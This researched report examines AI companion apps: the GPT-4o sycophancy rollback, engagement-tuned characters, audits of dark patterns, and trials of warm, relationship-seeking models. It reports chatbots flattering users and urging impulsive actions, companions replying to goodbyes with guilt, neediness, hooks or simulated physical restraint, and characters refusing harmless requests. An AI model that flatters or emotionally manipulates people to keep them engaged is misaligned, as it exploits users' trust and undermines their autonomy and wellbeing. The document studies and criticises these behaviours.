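The best-documented case of sycophancy from this kind of training involves a general-purpose assistant. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a since-retired model used in ChatGPT, and three days later it began withdrawing the update. OpenAI's first short account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May, reported that the updated model had not only flattered people but also ended up "validating doubts, fueling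 anger, urging impulsive actions, or reinforcing negative emotions".

The update combined several changes that had looked beneficial individually, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. The company wrote that user ratings "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses" and so probably amplified the shift. In some cases it had also seen stored memories about the user make sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence that memory did so broadly. This matters for companion apps because memory is a large part of what their users pay for.

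Before the launch, OpenAI's automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers, however, reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no launch test specifically for sycophancy, and its research on emotional reliance was not yet part of the launch process. It launched the new version because of the users' reactions, despite the testers' unease, and later described that decision as "the wrong call".

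OpenAI hedged its explanation and published no experiment that removed only the thumbs-up reward, so nobody outside the company can say how much user ratings were to blame. The episode is stronger evidence that a model can do well with the people who try it and still behave in ways its maker considers bad for them. Afterwards, OpenAI promised to treat personality problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B tests look good.

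### Calls, pictures and affection levels

Companies have published much less about the effects of voice and pictures than about text, though Meta is a partial exception. Nie and colleagues report that Meta first let users ask a character for an image, then in the next version had the character send images without being asked. Meta trained the language model to identify when a picture would suit the conversation and to write a description for a separate image generator. Several annotators had to agree that the timing was right and that the description fitted the preceding conversation.

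In a seven-day test, letting characters send images on request raised Meta's measure of how regularly people used them by 1.7%. The version with unprompted images added another 2.1%, although it included other improvements too. The best of Meta's later model updates raised the same measure by 8.8%, so better text could increase regular use considerably more than pictures did. Meta's images were not necessarily selfies, so these figures are only a rough guide to the effect of companion selfies.

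Replika charged for voice calls, whereas Character.AI made two-way calls free when it launched them in June 2024 and suggested using them for language practice and mock interviews. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, added animated talking companions to its Grok app in July 2025, at first for subscribers paying 30 dollars a month. The best known was Ani, an anime-style girlfriend with an affection level that rose as the user talked to her and eventually unlocked a more revealing outfit. Like Replika's earlier mood feature, the affection level presents more use of the app as progress in a relationship.

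The clearest account of how such features earn money comes from MiniMax, the Chinese company behind Talkie and its domestic counterpart Xingye. Its draft document for a Hong Kong stock market listing describes these apps as offering "emotionally responsive" virtual characters. In the first nine months of 2025 the two apps brought in 18.75 million dollars:

| Source of Talkie and Xingye revenue | January to September 2025 | Share |
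|---|---|---|
| Advertising | $11.2 million | 60% |
| Subscriptions | $6.6 million | 35% |
| Top-ups (credits for virtual items) | $1.0 million | 5% |

The apps had about 20 million users in an average month, so each user brought in less than a dollar over the nine months. MiniMax records advertising revenue when a user views or clicks on an advert, and it expects this income to grow as "user base and engagement levels expand". A company that earns so little from each user has a strong reason to want very many users who stay for a long time. But subscriptions are growing faster than advertising, which made up 75% of the apps' revenue in 2024.

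IANS's *Apple removes AI chatbot Talkie from App Store over sexual content concerns* (2026) reports that, according to company documents, people used MiniMax's apps Talkie and Xingye for an average of more than 70 minutes a day. At least for these two apps, this supports the senators' figure for daily use better than anything in their letter. Like the senators' figure, though, the average may cover only the days when people opened the app.

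Australia's ABC News and the Bureau of Investigative Journalism uncovered the documents in an investigation. *Apple Pulls MiniMax's Talkie From the App Store After Child-Safety Investigation* (Faisal, 2026) summarises the findings as showing that MiniMax designed Talkie to deepen users' emotional bonds. If that summary is accurate, it is more direct evidence of intent than a retention target, because a company can pursue retention without caring whether users feel close to anyone. Apple removed the app in November 2026, citing sexual content rather than attachment.

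### The companies' case

The companies reply that people use these features because they enjoy them. Irvine and colleagues argue that users who find a chatbot's replies captivating will talk for longer and come back more often, so time and retention are fair measures of quality. Chai's users also gave the full four stars to 84% of the replies they rated, although people who disliked the app may have left before rating anything. In a July press release, Chai AI (2026) calls its product "the most engaging social AI" and describes users who write interactive novels with it. The company reports annual revenue of more than $100 million. Its chief executive, William Beauchamp, says its safety work aims to delight customers and protect their long-term wellbeing.

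Some of the rise in engagement probably came from better replies, and Meta's paper has stronger evidence for this than Chai's press releases do. Over successive versions, Meta's characters broke users' instructions less often, with violations falling from 26.6% to 5.8% of replies in one test. They also lectured people less and refused fewer harmless requests. If someone writes a gruff detective, a model that keeps turning him into a polite assistant serves that user worse.

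Users also responded to some excesses by using the characters less. A reward model trained on users' conversations rated the replies of Meta's twelfth version higher than the previous version's 70.7% of the time, an unusually good score. But the characters had started to overuse emojis, and in the live test, use per active user fell by 2.9%. Meta then adjusted its training. A company that tracks engagement will therefore find out when its tuning has made the characters irritating, but not when it has produced something people like and would be better off without. OpenAI says roughly this happened with GPT-4o.

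Chai AI (2026) announced safeguards in March that don't depend on engagement. It had restricted the app to adults and was building suicide prevention data into its models' training. These measures could matter a great deal in a crisis, but they don't address how the app should treat an adult who is not in danger and talks to it for five hours a day. Meta's paper has the same gap. It lists eleven main properties that Meta tracked in replies, including emojis, length, positive sentiment and preachiness, but none of them measures flattery or how much users rely on a character.

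## What outside testers found inside the apps

Researchers outside the companies can download an app, pose as a new user and record what it does, though they cannot inspect the companies' reward models. Three teams did this in 2025, and one also ran experiments on how a companion's reply to a goodbye affects the person trying to leave.

### Five apps on factory-reset phones

For *Playing Games with My Heart* (Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026), a team led from Trinity College Dublin examined Replika, Linky, Paradot, HiWaifu and Nomi in November 2025. They started from a list of more than 130 apps and kept the five with the most users among those built around simulated relationships with customisable characters. They did not examine Character.AI or Chai, two of the three apps in the senators' letter.

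One researcher worked through each app from a script while recording the screen. The first round covered signing up and creating a character. In the second, the researcher opened every menu, sent a few messages and tried the memory, voice and image features without paying. The third began with buying in-app currency and a subscription, and included the steps for cancelling the subscription. The team also left each app alone for 4 hours and for 25 hours to see what notifications arrived. Two researchers separately annotated the later rounds of each app, then met to match up their notes. The team made 575 annotations in total.

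Nearly half of these (276) recorded dark patterns, which are interface choices that steer users against their own interests and to the company's benefit, whether or not the designer intended it. Rauh and colleagues sorted them into three groups. "Information flow" covers false, missing or late information, such as a feature that looks free until the user taps it. "Choice architecture" covers which options an app offers and how it presents them. In 53 of the 100 cases in this group, the app made one option much more prominent than another, often with a large "subscribe" button and a small X for declining. The third group covers patterns that didn't fit existing definitions, which were developed largely for shops, games and social media.

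| App | Information flow | Choice architecture | Other dark patterns | Anthropomorphic design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replika | 26 | 24 | 13 | 51 |
| Linky | 14 | 20 | 25 | 18 |
| Paradot | 18 | 13 | 20 | 58 |
| HiWaifu | 14 | 21 | 18 | 19 |
| Nomi | 15 | 22 | 13 | 25 |
| Total | 87 | 100 | 89 | 171 |

The apps have similar totals for dark patterns, from 50 in Nomi to 63 in Replika. They differ much more in anthropomorphic design, which presents a program as having human feelings, a body, a past or a life of its own. Paradot had 58 instances, while Linky had the fewest, with 18. So pressure to pay looks like standard practice, while developers differ on how human a character should seem. The counts are a rough measure, though, because a small close button counts as much as a false claim, and annotators can find more in an app with more screens. Linky also had 24 of the 32 instances of erotic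 or objectifying content.

About 36% of the 171 anthropomorphic instances implied that the character had inner states such as emotions or desires. Another 46 presented it as able to act in the physical world, for example by suggesting a walk or a coffee together. The team traced 84 instances to messages from the language model and 67 to the app's interface, and could not separate the two in the other 20. A company could therefore retrain its model to be less effusive and still leave much of the humanlike design in place. The annotators disagreed about only five instances. One disagreement was over whether a brain logo for the memory feature made the app seem too human.

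The characters said they had a connection with the tester very soon after the first messages, and they often expressed vulnerability and pining from the start. Disclosure theory describes a much more gradual exchange. Replika also keeps a "diary" of what the character supposedly did and thought while the user was away, and some entries seem designed to draw out personal disclosures. Replika, Linky and Paradot all measure the relationship in levels, which unlock features such as more "intimacy".

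The same three apps gave users in-app currency for opening the app each day. Linky put this reward on its subscription screen, so users who collected it probably also saw the subscription offers. Apps without daily rewards used other methods to bring people back, such as expressing worry after an absence or sending notifications. Linky sent dozens of notifications a day, most of them suggestive, and turning them off required changing at least four settings on two screens.

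The tester also told each companion that they were going to unsubscribe and delete the app. Nomi's companion replied, "Wait, please don't go! I value our friendship and would miss you deeply". Replika's asked why the tester wanted to cancel "our chats", and Linky's asked, "Why would you do that?" HiWaifu's companion made a mildly guilt-inducing remark and walked away, while Paradot sent no text, only a portrait with a blank expression. One reply per app is too few to show how typical these responses were.

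A short walk-through also can't show how a companion behaves after months of stored memories, or what the higher relationship levels unlock. The tester registered as a man who wanted to talk to women, and someone with a different profile might have met different characters. The team didn't measure how any of these designs affected users, but it searched 13,984 Google Play reviews for mentions of the behaviours it had recorded. In the small set of relevant reviews, people praised humanlike features more often than they complained about them, so some users want features the annotators flagged.

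### Thirty apps from across the market

The Dublin team studied popular apps, while Brigham, Qin and Kohno (2026) also included less popular ones in *Examining Risks in the AI Companion Application Ecosystem*. The three computer security researchers asked how an app's features might harm its users or let users harm other people. They searched Apple's and Google's app stores for "AI Companion", "AI Girlfriend" and "AI Boyfriend" and found 489 different apps. From these they took the ten with the most reviews, ten at random from the rest of the top tenth, and ten at random from the remaining 90%.

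In December 2025, one researcher went through all 30 apps using a nine-message script. The script was drawn from real chatbot conversations and began with "Hi" and ended with "im depressed".

Twelve of the apps had levels, including seven of the ten most reviewed. Six gave users in-app currency for watching adverts, and three gave it for time spent in the app. Anna AI Sweetheart, for example, gave one "gem" for every five minutes. Eight apps let users swipe through companions as on Tinder, and Virtual Girl displayed how far away each companion supposedly was, such as 24.9 km. On Kindroid, companions had their own social media profiles with posts and pictures. When the researcher went to delete a Replika account, the screen showed the words "Is this the end?" and a picture of the companion with crossed arms.

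Only two of the 30 apps showed a pop-up with a plea not to leave the chat, which appeared to come from the companion and suggested that leaving would be "cruel". This result isn't directly comparable with the higher Dublin figures because the two teams tested different things. Brigham and colleagues counted appeals in the interface, and their script did not include a goodbye, so they did not test how the companions would reply to one.

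Sixteen of the apps let users publish characters and browse other people's, which is closer to interactive fiction. Another 13 centred on one or a few companions, often marketed as a girlfriend or boyfriend. The last app barely worked. Brigham and colleagues suspect that users of the more intimate apps may be more likely to disclose sensitive information, though they did not test this.

Their evidence on what happens to users' disclosures is firmer because companies publish privacy policies. Of the 27 apps whose policies they found, 19 stated that the company collects users' interactions with companions, and 9 stated explicitly that user content would be used to train AI models. This is a separate problem from the bad replies that worried the senators, because the company would still hold a record of what the user had confided even if the companion responded well.

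Some of the risks affect people who have never used the apps. Fourteen apps let users base a companion's appearance on a photograph, and five of these also let them control features such as clothing or nudity. Someone could use these controls together to make sexual images of a real person without consent. The researchers inferred this risk from the controls and, for ethical reasons, did not test it.

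The testers were more cautious about humanlike design and engagement features, calling both "potential" dark patterns and asking for research on how users respond. They bought no subscriptions, so they relied on what the apps advertised about locked features. Their results may date quickly. After the walk-throughs, for example, Character.AI began requiring third-party age verification before users could chat with companions.

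### How companions answer a goodbye

Neither walk-through could show how often companions try to keep people from leaving. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Uğuralp (2025) tried to measure this in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*. (De Freitas also wrote the later paper on companions as "hyper attachment objects".) In a preliminary study of three apps, they found that nearly a quarter of users said goodbye before leaving, and users were more likely to do so after longer conversations. When a user says goodbye, the company can detect that they are about to leave while it still has a chance to change their mind.

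The researchers collected 200 replies to goodbyes from each of six apps. A GPT model played the user and exchanged four messages with the companion, then the researchers sent a stock farewell such as "I think I'll log off now". Only the companions' replies came from real products, though the paper's abstract describes the goodbyes as "real farewells". Two coders sorted the replies and agreed almost every time.

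| App | Farewells that drew a manipulative reply |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59.0% |
| Talkie | 57.0% |
| Replika | 31.0% |
| Character.AI | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The paper's headline figure of 37% is the average for the first five apps. Including Flourish, a wellness app, lowers the average to 31%. The paper's closing discussion puts the share at "nearly half", which its data do not support. Harvard VPAL's *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2026), a summary for a webinar on the study, uses the safer phrase "over one-third".

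Chai openly tunes its companions for engagement, yet it had the lowest rate of clingy farewells of the five apps, which suggests that such tuning doesn't always make companions clingy. Clingy farewells may put users off, in which case a reward model trained on users' behaviour would learn to avoid them. The researchers reached Chai through an API, a direct connection for software, so the replies they saw might differ from those in the app. Flourish produced no clingy farewells, which they attribute to its focus on wellbeing. One app is too little evidence to confirm that explanation, but it does show that a companion can let users leave without pressing them to stay.

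The manipulative replies came after only four exchanges, so they can't have depended on a long relationship. About a third suggested that the user was leaving too soon. In others, the companion appealed to its own need for the user, demanded an answer, hinted at something the user would miss, or described physically holding the user back. A few replies ignored the goodbye.

### What the replies did to people trying to leave

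To test whether these replies work, De Freitas and colleagues built a companion called Jessie on OpenAI's GPT-4 and had 1,161 adults chat with it for 15 minutes. Each participant then sent a goodbye and received either a polite farewell or one of five manipulative replies, assigned at random. They could end the conversation immediately or continue for up to ten minutes. The table gives the average time and number of messages after Jessie's reply, and how common each type was among the manipulative replies in the audit. Some of those replies fell into more than one type.

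| Jessie's reply | Share in the audit | Time stayed | Messages sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polite farewell: "Goodbye and take care" | not applicable | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
| Hook: "before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 15.5% | 98 seconds | 3.6 |
| Restraint: "Grabs you by the arm" | 13.4% | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
| Pressure to answer: "I didn't even get an answer!" | 19.8% | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
| Leaving too soon: "You're leaving already?" | 34.2% | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
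| Neediness: "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 21.1% | 42 seconds | 0.9 |

All five manipulative replies kept people longer than the polite one. Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025) repeated the study's most striking result, that engagement after a goodbye rose as much as 14-fold. That figure counts the messages people sent after the manipulative reply, and it is so large partly because people who received the polite farewell sent almost none. In absolute terms, the manipulative reply kept people about 80 seconds longer and drew three or four more messages.

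The comparison also has a weakness, because the polite farewell closes the conversation while the manipulative replies invite a response. If Jessie had asked a friendly question, such as whether the user had evening plans, some people would presumably have stayed to answer that too. Without a test of such a question, it is hard to tell how much of the effect came from manipulation and how much from simply continuing to talk. This uncertainty matters most for the hook, which had the mildest tone and worked best.

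Participants also rated how they felt when they received the reply. The researchers then tested whether each reply changed a feeling and whether people who felt it more strongly stayed longer or wrote more. Curiosity helped explain why the hook worked. For all five replies, anger helped explain why people sent more messages and words but not why they stayed longer, which is consistent with short, irritated answers. Enjoyment explained none of the effects.

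Guilt didn't either, which counts against the idea that a needy message works by making users feel responsible for the companion. The researchers had expected guilt to depend on an established relationship, so the idea may still hold for long-term users. But people who had just met the companion stayed less than half a minute longer after the needy reply than after the polite one.

The researchers also read 250 of the conversations that continued, 50 for each manipulative reply. In about three-quarters of them, people said again that they wanted to leave. About 43% were polite, and one person whom Jessie had "grabbed" by the arm offered to come back "Maybe after 8:00 pm EST". Others were less patient and replied with remarks such as "weirdo...". The polite replies recall the politeness towards computers that Clifford Nass observed. They suggest that a companion can delay someone's departure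 just by acting as if leaving required an explanation.

A second experiment, with 1,160 US adults, found that the hook worked just as well after 5 minutes of conversation as after 15. People who received the hook rated their curiosity at about 68 on a 100-point scale, compared with 51 for those who received the polite farewell, but they expected no more enjoyment from continuing. This kind of influence evidently doesn't require attachment, though the experiment can't show what attachment would add. Harvard Gazette reports an earlier finding by De Freitas that about half of Replika's users have a romantic relationship with their companion, and the hook might affect those users very differently.

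In the last experiment, 1,137 adults read a goodbye exchange from an invented app and rated how likely they would be to stop using it. The average was 46 out of 100 after a neutral farewell, 70 after the needy reply and 74 after the physical restraint. It was 43 after the hook, not reliably different from the neutral farewell. People saw the hook as more manipulative than the neutral farewell, but apparently not enough to want to leave the app.

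These were stated intentions about a fictional product, so they may not predict what real customers would do. Still, they suggest that a company watching complaints and cancellations would have more reason to drop the clingy replies than the hook, which had kept people longest. Harvard VPAL adds that people who sense an attempt to manipulate them are less likely to continue out of curiosity, which offers some protection, but only to users who notice what the companion is doing.

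### How apps sell generated pictures

Nineteen of the 30 apps that Brigham and colleagues examined let users generate images of a companion. Apps often sell access to these images, for example by charging in-app currency for each one, and some require users to reach a certain relationship level before asking for a photo. Five apps sold or explicitly allowed "spicy" or "NSFW" (sexually explicit) images or videos. Seven let users dress their companion, mostly for payment, and six of these offered items such as underwear, bikinis or lingerie.

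Users may struggle to tell what they are buying. Rauh and colleagues found subscription offers that did not make clear how many images each tier included. In all five apps they tested, users did not learn that a feature cost money until they tried to use it. All five also had in-app currencies, which make real spending harder to track and can leave users with a small balance that they can use only by buying more.

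In *Testimony of Omny Miranda Martone* (2025), Martone told a US Senate subcommittee that some companions had sent users blurred nude images and then required a premium subscription to see them. Martone, who heads the Sexual Violence Prevention Association, cited Drexel University researchers who had studied user reviews of Replika. These are therefore second-hand reports from users, and they may describe an older version of the app. The Dublin team recorded no erotic or objectifying content in Replika in November 2025, but its tester was a new user and might not have triggered such messages.

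Users who pay may also get worse pictures than they expected. The images that Rauh and colleagues generated seemed lower in quality than those the apps displayed, though the team generated too few for a systematic comparison. One image from Nomi had a badly formed hand. The team suggests that the quality gap may reflect attempts to save money, since image models are expensive to run. Replika and HiWaifu sometimes returned an unclear error message instead of a picture.

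These findings show how attachment could make pictures easier to sell, though not that pictures make people more attached. Anyone can get a generated portrait of a stranger elsewhere, so a user who pays for a picture of their companion is probably paying because of who it is supposed to show. Replika's early offer of a selfie to Claire Boine makes more sense as a sales technique than as a sign of closeness.

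### The complaint against Replika

In January 2025, about two months before the senators' letter, three advocacy groups asked the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, to investigate Replika's maker, Luka, over some of these practices. Tech Justice Law Project's *TJLP, Young People's Alliance, and Encode File FTC Complaint* (2025) alleges that Luka broke the law through deceptive marketing and product design, and that its advertising targeted vulnerable people. Chow (2025) reported the filing for TIME in *AI App Replika Accused of Deceptive Marketing*.

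Encode, a youth-led group that campaigns on AI policy, was one of the three. Its vice president of public policy, Adam Billen, accused Replika of promising a girlfriend and therapist who would cure users' loneliness and treat their mental illness. Encode alleged that users instead got a platform "engineered to exploit users for their time, money, and personal data". In a separate post, Encode listed "intimate images sent on demand" among Replika's premium features, alongside deeper romantic relationships and video calls. These are allegations, and a petition to the FTC does not establish that any of them is true.

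A later audit gives some independent support to the charge of deceptive design. Of the seven plainly false statements that Rauh and colleagues recorded across their five apps, five were in Replika, which also had the most missing and misleading information. However, the team tested Replika about ten months after the complaint and did not assess whether it broke US law. The evidence is mixed on the charge that Replika presents itself as a therapist. Its store listing in late 2025 still advertised better mental wellbeing, but of the 30 apps that Brigham and colleagues tested, only Replika warned users that its companion "cannot provide medical advice".

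## Experiments on warm, relationship-seeking messages

The companions that the Dublin team tested claimed a connection within a few messages. To learn how weeks of such messages affect people, researchers have to control how warm the companion is throughout that time. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, did this with more than 3,500 UK adults. Most of the team work at the University of Oxford or the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body.

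They studied relationship-seeking, which they define as behaviour that builds a bond between a model and its user. This includes humanlike cues (a personality, humour, simulated emotion, claims of lived experience) and ways of deepening the relationship, such as increasingly personal disclosures and signs of investment in the user.

### A dial for warmth

A language model passes text through a stack of layers, and at each layer it represents the text as long lists of numbers called activations. A steering vector is another list of the same length, which researchers add to the activations while the model runs. Adding it pushes the replies towards a trait, and subtracting it pushes them away. Kirk and colleagues applied theirs at layer 31 of Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta:

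$$A_{\text{steered}} = A + \lambda v$$

Here $A$ stands for the activations at that layer, $v$ for the steering vector and $\lambda$ for the dose. The trial used doses of -1, -0.5, 0, +0.5 and +1. At 0 the model behaves as usual, at +1 it is at its warmest, and at -1 it is cold and formal.

To find $v$, the team used about 16,000 training examples, each pairing a warm reply with a cold reply to the same message. The model's own parameters stayed fixed. Training searched for the $v$ that gave this expression the highest average value:

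$$\log \sigma\left( d\beta \left[ \log \frac{\pi(w \mid A + dv)}{\pi(w \mid A)} - \log \frac{\pi(c \mid A + dv)}{\pi(c \mid A)} \right] \right)$$

- $\pi(w \mid A)$ is the probability that the rest of the model gives to the warm reply $w$, and $\pi(c \mid A)$ is the same for the cold reply $c$. Each fraction compares a reply's probability with and without the vector.
- $d$ is +1 or -1 at random, so that the vector learns to work in both directions.
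- $\beta$, set at 0.1, controls how far the steered model departs from the original.
- $\sigma$ is the function in Meta's reward model that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1.

When $d$ is +1, the expression grows as adding the vector makes the warm reply more likely and the cold one less likely.

A companion app would normally write "be warm and caring" into the persona, but written instructions suit an experiment poorly because they give uneven doses and users can persuade a model to drop them. On a 10-point automated score of relationship-seeking, each extra unit of steering strength ($\lambda$) added 2.39 points, while equivalent steps in a written prompt added 1.83 points with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and only 0.78 with GPT-4o. The team also simulated users who asked for a different style halfway through, for example by telling the model to act more like a tool. The steered model's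 score moved by less than a quarter of a point, while the prompted models' scores dropped by about four points. This test used doses of ±1.5, stronger than any in the trial, so participants may have found the trial's milder doses easier to override.

The vector barely reduced the model's coherence, but it changed how readily the model agreed with people. Scores on a sycophancy test rose from 36.9% at a dose of -1.5 to 88.6% at +1.5. The trial therefore can't separate the effects of warmth from those of agreement. It also can't separate warmth from neediness, a distinction needed to test the caregiving account of attachment.

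### Four weeks of conversation

The main trial enrolled 2,028 adults, recruited to match the UK census on age, gender and race. Participants talked to the AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, and 1,820 of them reached the final session. Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned about 400 people to each of the five doses. They also randomised the topic (emotional and personal matters, or UK policy debates) and whether the model received summaries of earlier conversations. Another 1,506 people had a single conversation and answered a follow-up survey about a month later. People were not randomly assigned between the two studies, so comparisons between them are weaker evidence than comparisons within either one.

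The main results compare the two warm doses with the two cold ones and leave out the unsteered model. Some of a six-point gap may therefore come from the cold models being unusually cold, so the gap doesn't show how much warmth adds to an ordinary chatbot.

| Outcome, on a scale of 0 to 100 | Warm minus cold |
|---|---|
| Sees the AI as a friend rather than a tool | +14.48 |
| Thinks AI seems conscious | +11.01 |
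| Feels connected and understood | +10.34 |
| Finds the AI engaging | +7.40 |
| Feels sad when the week's conversations end | +6.04 |
| Expects to seek AI companionship in future | +5.83 |
| Finds the AI likeable | +5.44 |
| Believes AI really is conscious | +4.93 |
| Relies on the AI | +2.71 |
| Feels comfortable sharing personal thoughts | +2.47 |
| Finds the AI helpful | +0.22 (no clear difference) |

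The warm models' advantage in engagingness shrank over time. In the first session, people rated them 11 points more engaging than the cold models, and by the twentieth the gap was 4 points. Ratings of the warm models fell by 0.17 points a session while those of the cold models rose by 0.19, so about half of the narrowing came from people getting used to a cold AI and starting to like it. A company that tests its models only in single conversations would overestimate how much users will enjoy a warm one a month later.

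Appeal, sadness at parting and interest in future companionship all peaked at a moderate dose of warmth (+0.5) and were lower at +1. Kirk and colleagues compare this to the "uncanny valley", the discomfort people feel at robots that look nearly human. Another possible explanation is disclosure theory's prediction that intimate talk works only when it builds up gradually.

Memory, which companion apps advertise heavily, made no difference to how engaging, likeable or helpful participants found the AI, although they did notice it. When asked whether the AI seemed to remember earlier conversations, they gave an average of 83.6 out of 100 with memory and 33.0 without. Among people whose AI had no memory, the warm models still scored 13.2 points higher on this question than the cold ones, so a warm manner can apparently make an AI seem to remember more.

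The self-disclosure results give less support to the senators' argument that intimacy leads people to reveal sensitive things. Comfort with sharing personal thoughts averaged 68 out of 100 across all the groups, and warmth added less than 3 points. The topic mattered more, with people who discussed emotional matters scoring 6.66 points higher on comfort with sharing than those who discussed policy, and 8.61 points higher on reliance. Some of this difference is unsurprising, since people discussing policies such as rail fares have less reason to confide. The gap in comfort also more than doubled over the month, which suggests that confiding in a chatbot gets easier with practice, whether or not the chatbot is warm.

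### Liking and wanting

Addiction researchers distinguish liking something, the pleasure it gives, from wanting it, the drive to get more. The two usually go together, but a smoker can crave a cigarette they barely enjoy. Kirk and colleagues counted ratings of engagingness and likeability as liking, and sadness at the end of the week's conversations as wanting.

In the warm groups, liking gradually fell while wanting, measured by sadness, rose. Sadness grew by about 1.9 points a week across all doses, and faster at warmer ones. Over the same weeks, people came to feel less understood by the AI, and this decline was also steeper at warmer doses. In a friendship, the early excitement also fades, but friends normally come to understand each other better.

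Future intentions are arguably a more direct measure of wanting. Warm models raised people's stated likelihood of seeking AI companionship by 5.83 points and emotional topics raised it by 7.50, while a single conversation had no detectable effect a month later. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) draws on a 28-day trial in which participants talked to ChatGPT every day. Its full title adds that such support "shifts preferences even when it is not". People given personal topics had more emotionally supportive conversations than those who could talk about anything (43.1% against 9.6%). The trial's design closely resembles that of the MIT Media Lab group's four-week trial, so the two may not be independent evidence.

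Kirk and colleagues also sorted individuals by whether their liking and wanting of the AI rose or fell over time. Both rose for 45.2% of people and both fell for 18.1%. Another 13.8% liked the AI more but wanted it less. The remaining 23.0% wanted it more but liked it less, a pattern the team calls a sign of dependency forming. They estimated that one extra person would show this pattern for every 23 people who used a warm model instead of a cold one. The estimate rose to one in 11 when people discussed emotional topics with a warm model instead of policy with a cold one.

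Those ratios are less alarming than they sound. The sorting used only the direction of each trend, so someone whose enjoyment fell and sadness rose slightly was grouped with someone who became miserable. Because sadness also rose at every dose, mainly in the last week, when everyone was about to lose access, a small drop in enjoyment was enough to put most people in the "dependency" group.

### Is sadness at parting attachment?

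The measure of separation distress was agreement with one statement, "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week". An average difference of 6 points could mean that nearly everyone felt slightly sadder. It could also mean that one person in ten felt 60 points sadder and the rest felt no different, which would be much more worrying.

Some of the sadness may have been about the study ending rather than about losing the AI, since participants earned £12 an hour plus bonuses and 93.2% said they enjoyed the study. This could help explain the rise in the final week, but not the difference between warm and cold models, because both groups were losing the same pay.

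To check the questionnaires against behaviour, the team told participants at the end that the servers would shut down. They could say goodbye to their AI or finish at once, and saying goodbye took extra time for no extra pay. Overall, 44% said goodbye, and they reported much more sadness than those who didn't (65.6 against 35.9). After a single conversation, the odds of a goodbye were about half as high, which works out to roughly 28% of people. Some participants probably said goodbye only out of the kind of politeness Clifford Nass observed.

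Goodbyes were most common at the moderate warm dose but also fairly common at the coldest dose, so the overall difference between warm and cold was not statistically significant. After saying goodbye to the coldest model, 15.8% of people felt more negative about it, compared with 2.0% to 3.5% at the other doses.

The trial directly measured only one of the four markers of attachment, separation distress. Its reliance measure included wishing to discuss problems with the AI between sessions, which comes close to treating it as a safe haven, but warmth raised reliance by less than 3 points. The trial did not test whether people explored the world more confidently because of the AI. "Attachment", the word Kirk and colleagues use for the result, seems too strong for what happened to the average participant. The trial does show that warmth causes some separation distress in people who never asked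 for a companion.

They also had very little exposure. Twenty sessions of five to ten minutes total 100 to 200 minutes, which the average user of Talkie or Xingye, at more than 70 minutes a day, would reach in less than three days. Heavier use might produce a stronger bond or make people tire of the companion sooner, but this trial can't show which.

### Health, friendship and beliefs about consciousness

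People felt slightly better after talking to a warm model than after talking to a cold one, by 2.53 points on a 100-point scale, but this benefit also faded over the month and did not lead to better emotional or social health. The team gave participants standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, wellbeing, loneliness and social contact before and after the four weeks, then combined the answers into one score for emotional health and one for social health. Warm and cold models differed by 0.00 standard deviations (SD, a measure of how widely people's scores vary) on emotional health (confidence interval -0.05 to 0.05) and by 0.04 SD on social health (-0.02 to 0.10). These intervals rule out a sizeable average benefit or harm from warmth at this level of use.

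People who discussed emotional matters ended the month with slightly worse emotional health (by 0.06 SD) than those who debated policy. They were no worse off than people who had only one conversation, while the policy group was slightly better off. Kirk and colleagues interpret this as a missed benefit more than a direct harm, though this interpretation relies on the weaker comparison, the one between the two studies.

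Warmth had its largest effect on whether people saw the AI as a friend or a tool. Most still leaned towards "tool", but warm models moved the average 14.48 points towards "friend". This difference was present after a week and then stayed about the same.

People who had used warm models were also more likely to report that AI in general seems conscious and, to a smaller extent, that it really is, though most participants still rejected the second idea. A single warm conversation did not clearly shift that belief, so it seems to take repeated contact with one friendly system to change what people think about AI as a whole. This result complicates the earlier point that adults who use companions know they are talking to software, because someone can know that and still come to think the software has feelings.

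### How warm ordinary models have become

Kirk and colleagues also had 100 language models released between 2023 and 2025 answer 100 test prompts. GPT-4.1 scored the replies for relationship-seeking from 1 to 10. Scores rose by 0.95 points a year, and the median model from 2025 behaved like the steered Llama at a dose of 0.28.

They warn that this is near the dose with the greatest psychological impact. That is fair, though 0.28 is only about halfway between the plain Llama and the +0.5 peak, and with only five doses tested, the true peak could be some way to either side. The test also used one reply per prompt, so it measured how models open a conversation more than how they behave over a relationship. Companion apps also give their models a persona, which could raise the dose considerably, perhaps past the point where people start to find it off-putting.

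### Fifteen minutes with a companion

The Kirk trial compared warm AI with cold AI, so it can't show whether a warm companion is better than having none. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024) tested that in a series of experiments on US adults. In one, people spent 15 minutes chatting with a chatbot or another person, watching YouTube, or doing nothing, and rated their loneliness out of 100 before and after.

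Loneliness fell by 6.8 points among people who used the chatbot and by 7.1 among those who talked with another person. It fell by 3.1 among those who watched YouTube, which was not a statistically significant change, and rose by 4.9 among those who did nothing. Each group had only 37 to 58 people, too few to detect a modest difference between the chatbot and the human.

Another experiment suggests that warmth was responsible for much of the relief. De Freitas and colleagues gave the same model, GPT-4, three different sets of instructions:

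| Chatbot | Fall in loneliness | Felt heard (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Caring companion | 8.7 points | 70.6 |
| Formal assistant | 2.1 points | 24.9 |
| Bot limited to grammar, sums and unit conversion | none | 11.5 |

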